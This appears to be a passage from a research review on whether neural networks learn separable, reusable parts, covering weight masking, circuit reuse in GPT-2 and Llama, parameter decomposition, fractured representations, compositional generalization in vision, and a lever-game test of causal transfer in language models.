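Networks that had learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers used partly separate weights for the two operations, mostly in the middle layers. Networks were much worse at reusing weights when the same operation was needed twice. In one test, a network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The networks learned addition separately for each pair, although they could have used the same weights for both. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights for a + b, accuracy on a + b fell to 20% in a feed-forward network and 2% in an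 LSTM, but accuracy on c + d was still 94% and 100%.

The researchers suggest that reuse is hard because the network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, and then send each answer to the right output. An ordinary network has only its weights for both this routing and the addition. Modular designs can use a router or attention for the routing, as SCOFF does when it applies one schema to several objects.

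Spare capacity may also have reduced reuse. In another test, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. Learning a new first layer would have been enough for each task, yet the network reused few of the weights in its later layers until it ran out of free ones.

The last test used commands such as "jump twice", which a network had to translate into moves. Csordás and colleagues trained the network on every kind of command, then trained masks on a restricted set that followed the same rules. The resulting subnetworks did much worse on the commands left out. When the restricted set contained "jump" only by itself, the mask deleted almost half of the output weights for jumping. The network had apparently stored weights for particular combinations, but a mask deletes any weights its training examples don't require, so the test may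 exaggerate how specialized the weights are.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, objected that these masks covered groups of commands rather than operations such as "repeat". They looked for subnetworks that handle one step of a larger task. In one task, a network was given four images and had to pick the one that broke the rule that two shapes touch and one is inside the other. A subnetwork for "inside" should detect images that break only that half of the rule, and deleting it should leave the network able to detect images that break the "touching" half.

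Many of the networks showed this pattern, including a small language model that checked grammatical agreement. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in language but not in vision. The results also varied within a single image network, which had a compact subnetwork for "touching" but spread its processing of the number of shapes more widely.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found specialization and Lepori and colleagues did not test whether a subnetwork from one task also serves another. Both methods require the researcher to name the subtask in advance. Masks are also trained, so a mask may find a useful subnetwork that the full network never relied on. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by masking networks with random weights, and three of their vision results were no better than the results from those random networks.

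*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) provides more direct evidence of reuse. The researchers extracted subnetworks for addition, multiplication and squaring from one network and chained them, without retraining, to compute a(a + b) and the equivalent a² + ab. This also worked when the original training had not encouraged sparse connections, but the subnetworks were much larger and more diffuse. The researchers specified the order of the steps, so the experiment does not show whether a network would find it on its own.

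### Components that several tasks share

Researchers often study language models with *patching*. They run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. The components that matter for a task form its *circuit*. Many of them are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In the first, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert and stops just before naming the person Robert gives a ring to, and the model has to continue with "Matthew". In the second, the text lists colored objects and asks for the color of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the text and copy it, and the two circuits shared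 25 of 32 attention heads (78%).

The model was nearly perfect on the name task but only 49.6% accurate on the color task. In the name task, some heads mark the repeated name as one to ignore. In the color task, the same heads spread this signal over all the colors, which made it useless. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the color circuit behave more like the name circuit, and accuracy on the color task rose to 93.7%.

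In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that overlap alone is weaker evidence of reuse than it looks. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, including feed-forward blocks as well as attention heads. Deleting a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task only slightly more than deleting another task's circuit, by an average of 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. Most of the overlap came from large feed-forward blocks that every task needs.

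The extraction method also affected the resulting circuits more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

Unlike deleting whole components, deleting a task's individual neurons hurt that task far more than others. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Whole components are therefore too coarse to isolate one task, while the neurons involved vary too much between examples to describe a task in general.

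Merullo and colleagues' result holds up fairly well against this criticism. They compared only attention heads, and they point out that the name circuit shares essentially no heads with a circuit for comparing numbers that other researchers found in a smaller GPT-2. Their repair also tested what the heads do, not just which heads the tasks share.

The clearest case of reuse in a larger model is a subcircuit that counts down. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a set length that ended in a given word. Three attention heads in one layer tracked how many words remained. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end.

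They then gave the model two random strings of equal length and the beginning of a third. The model predicted that the third string would be as long as the others. When the researchers replaced the activity at the end of the first two strings with activity from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end sooner. The same three heads compared the current position with this inferred length. The researchers also searched ordinary text and found further uses, such as formatting tables and predicting the end of a tweet quoted in a news article. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents lengths in the same geometric arrangement when predicting line breaks.

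The model learned a counter without being explicitly trained to count or given a module for counting. This is good evidence that a monolithic network can learn a part once and reuse it for tasks that look unrelated. It isn't evidence about causal knowledge, because a counter need not correspond to any real-world process that produces the text.

Other studies of language models report partial sharing:

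- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two ways of prompting a model for the same task shared 73% of one kind of head on average, while unrelated tasks often used different heads.
- In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), searches on different tasks returned different heads, but the results kept including a common core that also worked on other tasks.
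- *Weight Patching* (2026) found limited overlap among the most important heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks.

A component shared across tasks may also play a different role in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility by changing the task while keeping the facts fixed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that components are or are not reused in a new setting.

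### Splitting the weights without naming the subtasks

A newer approach, *parameter decomposition*, does not require researchers to name the subtasks or to assume that heads and neurons are the natural parts. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces. A small example shows how this differs from masking. Suppose one layer has the weights

W = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This table is the sum of two simpler ones:

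W = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

For the input (1, 1), the second table gives (0, 0), so the first table alone produces the correct output, (3, 3). For the input (1, −1), only the second table contributes, and the output is (1, −1). The layer therefore has two parts that work on different inputs. A weight mask would miss them, because both outputs require all four of the original weights.

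*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version of this method in which every piece was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by using simple tables like the two above. The latest version, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the first in this line to cover a full language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for pieces that meet four conditions:

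1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
3. The output stays the same when the researchers delete the other pieces, in any combination.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third condition is the most demanding. Earlier methods deleted random combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces, while this method searches for the combination whose deletion changes the output most. If even that deletion has little effect, the remaining pieces probably produce the output.

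Many of the resulting pieces had interpretable roles, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. This may help explain why counting shared heads gives mixed results. The researchers also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The method assumes that a network uses only some of its parts on each input, then searches for the division that best fits this assumption. Finding sparse parts is therefore less surprising than finding parts that hold up under adversarial deletion. The experiments also don't test whether the parts help with a new task or whether larger models divide as cleanly.

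### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

A network can also behave perfectly while its parts are badly organized. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary training usually produces this result. They call a representation *fractured* if it stores one idea in several unconnected places, and *entangled* if changing one thing also disturbs things that should be independent. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

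Kumar and colleagues' main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each image by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a color. One of these networks draws a skull. They trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull, and the two images look identical.

The networks were very different internally. The Picbreeder network represented the skull's symmetry in its early layers, and changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The trained copy showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing any of its weights distorted the whole picture.

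For language models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals all three times it was asked. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that a larger model might have learned a single way to add or might just have covered more cases, and its answers aren't enough to tell which.

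The skull experiment clearly shows that networks with identical behavior can have different internal parts. It is a poor test of large networks trained on varied data, because the copy learned from one image, which put little pressure on it to store symmetry in a reusable form. The researchers ask whether training on many skulls would unify the representation, but they leave that experiment to others.

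In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the difference affects later learning. Their simplest case is the function y = |x|. A network built by hand can compute |x| once and multiply it by a single weight k, which starts at 1. If training on positive inputs raises k to 1.2, the slope changes on both sides of zero, and training k back to 1 restores both. In an ordinary network, the same training can disturb the output for negative inputs, and the damage can build up over repeated rounds.

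The unified networks forgot much less, both on this function and on Picbreeder images. New networks trained to imitate the unified representations also forgot less, so the benefit doesn't depend on how the original networks were produced. But the unified structure could still break if the new slope was too far from the old one. The test detects entanglement better than fracture, because a network with completely separate weights for positive and negative inputs would also keep its negative side intact, although it would never carry the new slope across.

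An ordinary network can apparently learn more orderly representations if its training rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for activity that was easy to compress. On division modulo 97, a transformer normally memorizes its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the extra reward, it reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The transformer had no built-in modules, so the result supports better organization but not modular architecture in particular. The new problems were of the same kind as the training examples, so the experiment did not test transfer to another task.

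### Varied combinations and reusable representations

Research on image recognition partly answers Kumar and colleagues' question about many skulls. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, accuracy still dropped sharply on unseen combinations of attributes, such as color and shape, even with four times as many training images. The drops shrank when the researchers added new combinations, or new colors or shapes, to the training data.

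The networks' representations changed in three stages as the training data covered more of the possible combinations. Below about 10% coverage, the networks didn't represent the attributes reliably. Between roughly 25% and 75%, a simple decoder could read each attribute, but accuracy on new combinations was only 60–80%. Above 75%, the representations became nearly additive, and accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets. Reading a component from a network's activity, as Redhardt and colleagues did, is therefore weaker evidence of a reusable part than it may seem.

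In an additive representation, an image of a red square is the sum of one list of numbers for "red" and another for "square". A learner can then work out a combination it has never seen:

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

The paper proves that, with perfectly additive representations and sufficiently independent lists, two combinations per attribute value are enough to recognize the rest. With ten colors and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. The large pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2 came close for some attributes but not for others. CLIP did best on color and DINOv2 on shape.

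The proof shows how much a good representation would save once a network has it, but the experiments suggest that learning one requires training on most of the combinations. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the best version of each model was chosen by its test accuracy.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) makes a similar case for text. Programs in different languages often perform the same computation, and training on many sources that share a core favors storing that core once. In a test with artificial languages, transformers that could look back only eight positions reused shared functions. Transformers with unrestricted attention predicted the text about as well but showed much weaker reuse at the positions examined, though they may have stored the functions elsewhere. With the same data, the architecture can affect where reusable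 parts form.

### Transfer of causal structure in people and language models

Unlike this work, *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a general network carries causal knowledge from one setting to another. It tested four language models on a game from a 2018 study of 80 people. A room has seven levers and a door. The player must find three ways to open the door within 30 attempts, each with two lever moves and a try at the door. In some rooms one lever unlocks several others, and in the rest several levers unlock the same one. A new room keeps this causal structure but changes the levers' positions and colors.

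The people had experience with earlier rooms, while the models read a description of all three solutions from one earlier room. The table gives the average number of attempts.

| Player | Without earlier room | With earlier room | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | 0.266 |
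| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 0.003 |

Only the people and Gemini 3 Flash had statistically significant improvements. Claude's average gain of 18% was close to Gemini's 19%, but its results varied more, so Claude may still have benefited. Gemini needed fewer attempts without help than people did with help.

Xiang and colleagues put more weight on when the gains appeared. People needed 4.99 attempts to find their first solution in the new room, down from 8.97, but no model improved significantly on its first solution. Gemini's gain came on its second solution, which took 1.13 attempts instead of 3.30. The researchers conclude that models have to connect the old structure to the new room before they can use it, and that models differ from people in kind.

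The data don't fully support that conclusion. A player who knows the structure still has to find out which lever plays which role, so that knowledge should help more with later solutions than with the first. People may also have started faster because they had practiced the game, while the models had only read about it. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The game measures only behavior, so a model could contain a reusable representation of the structure and still fail by not applying it in time.
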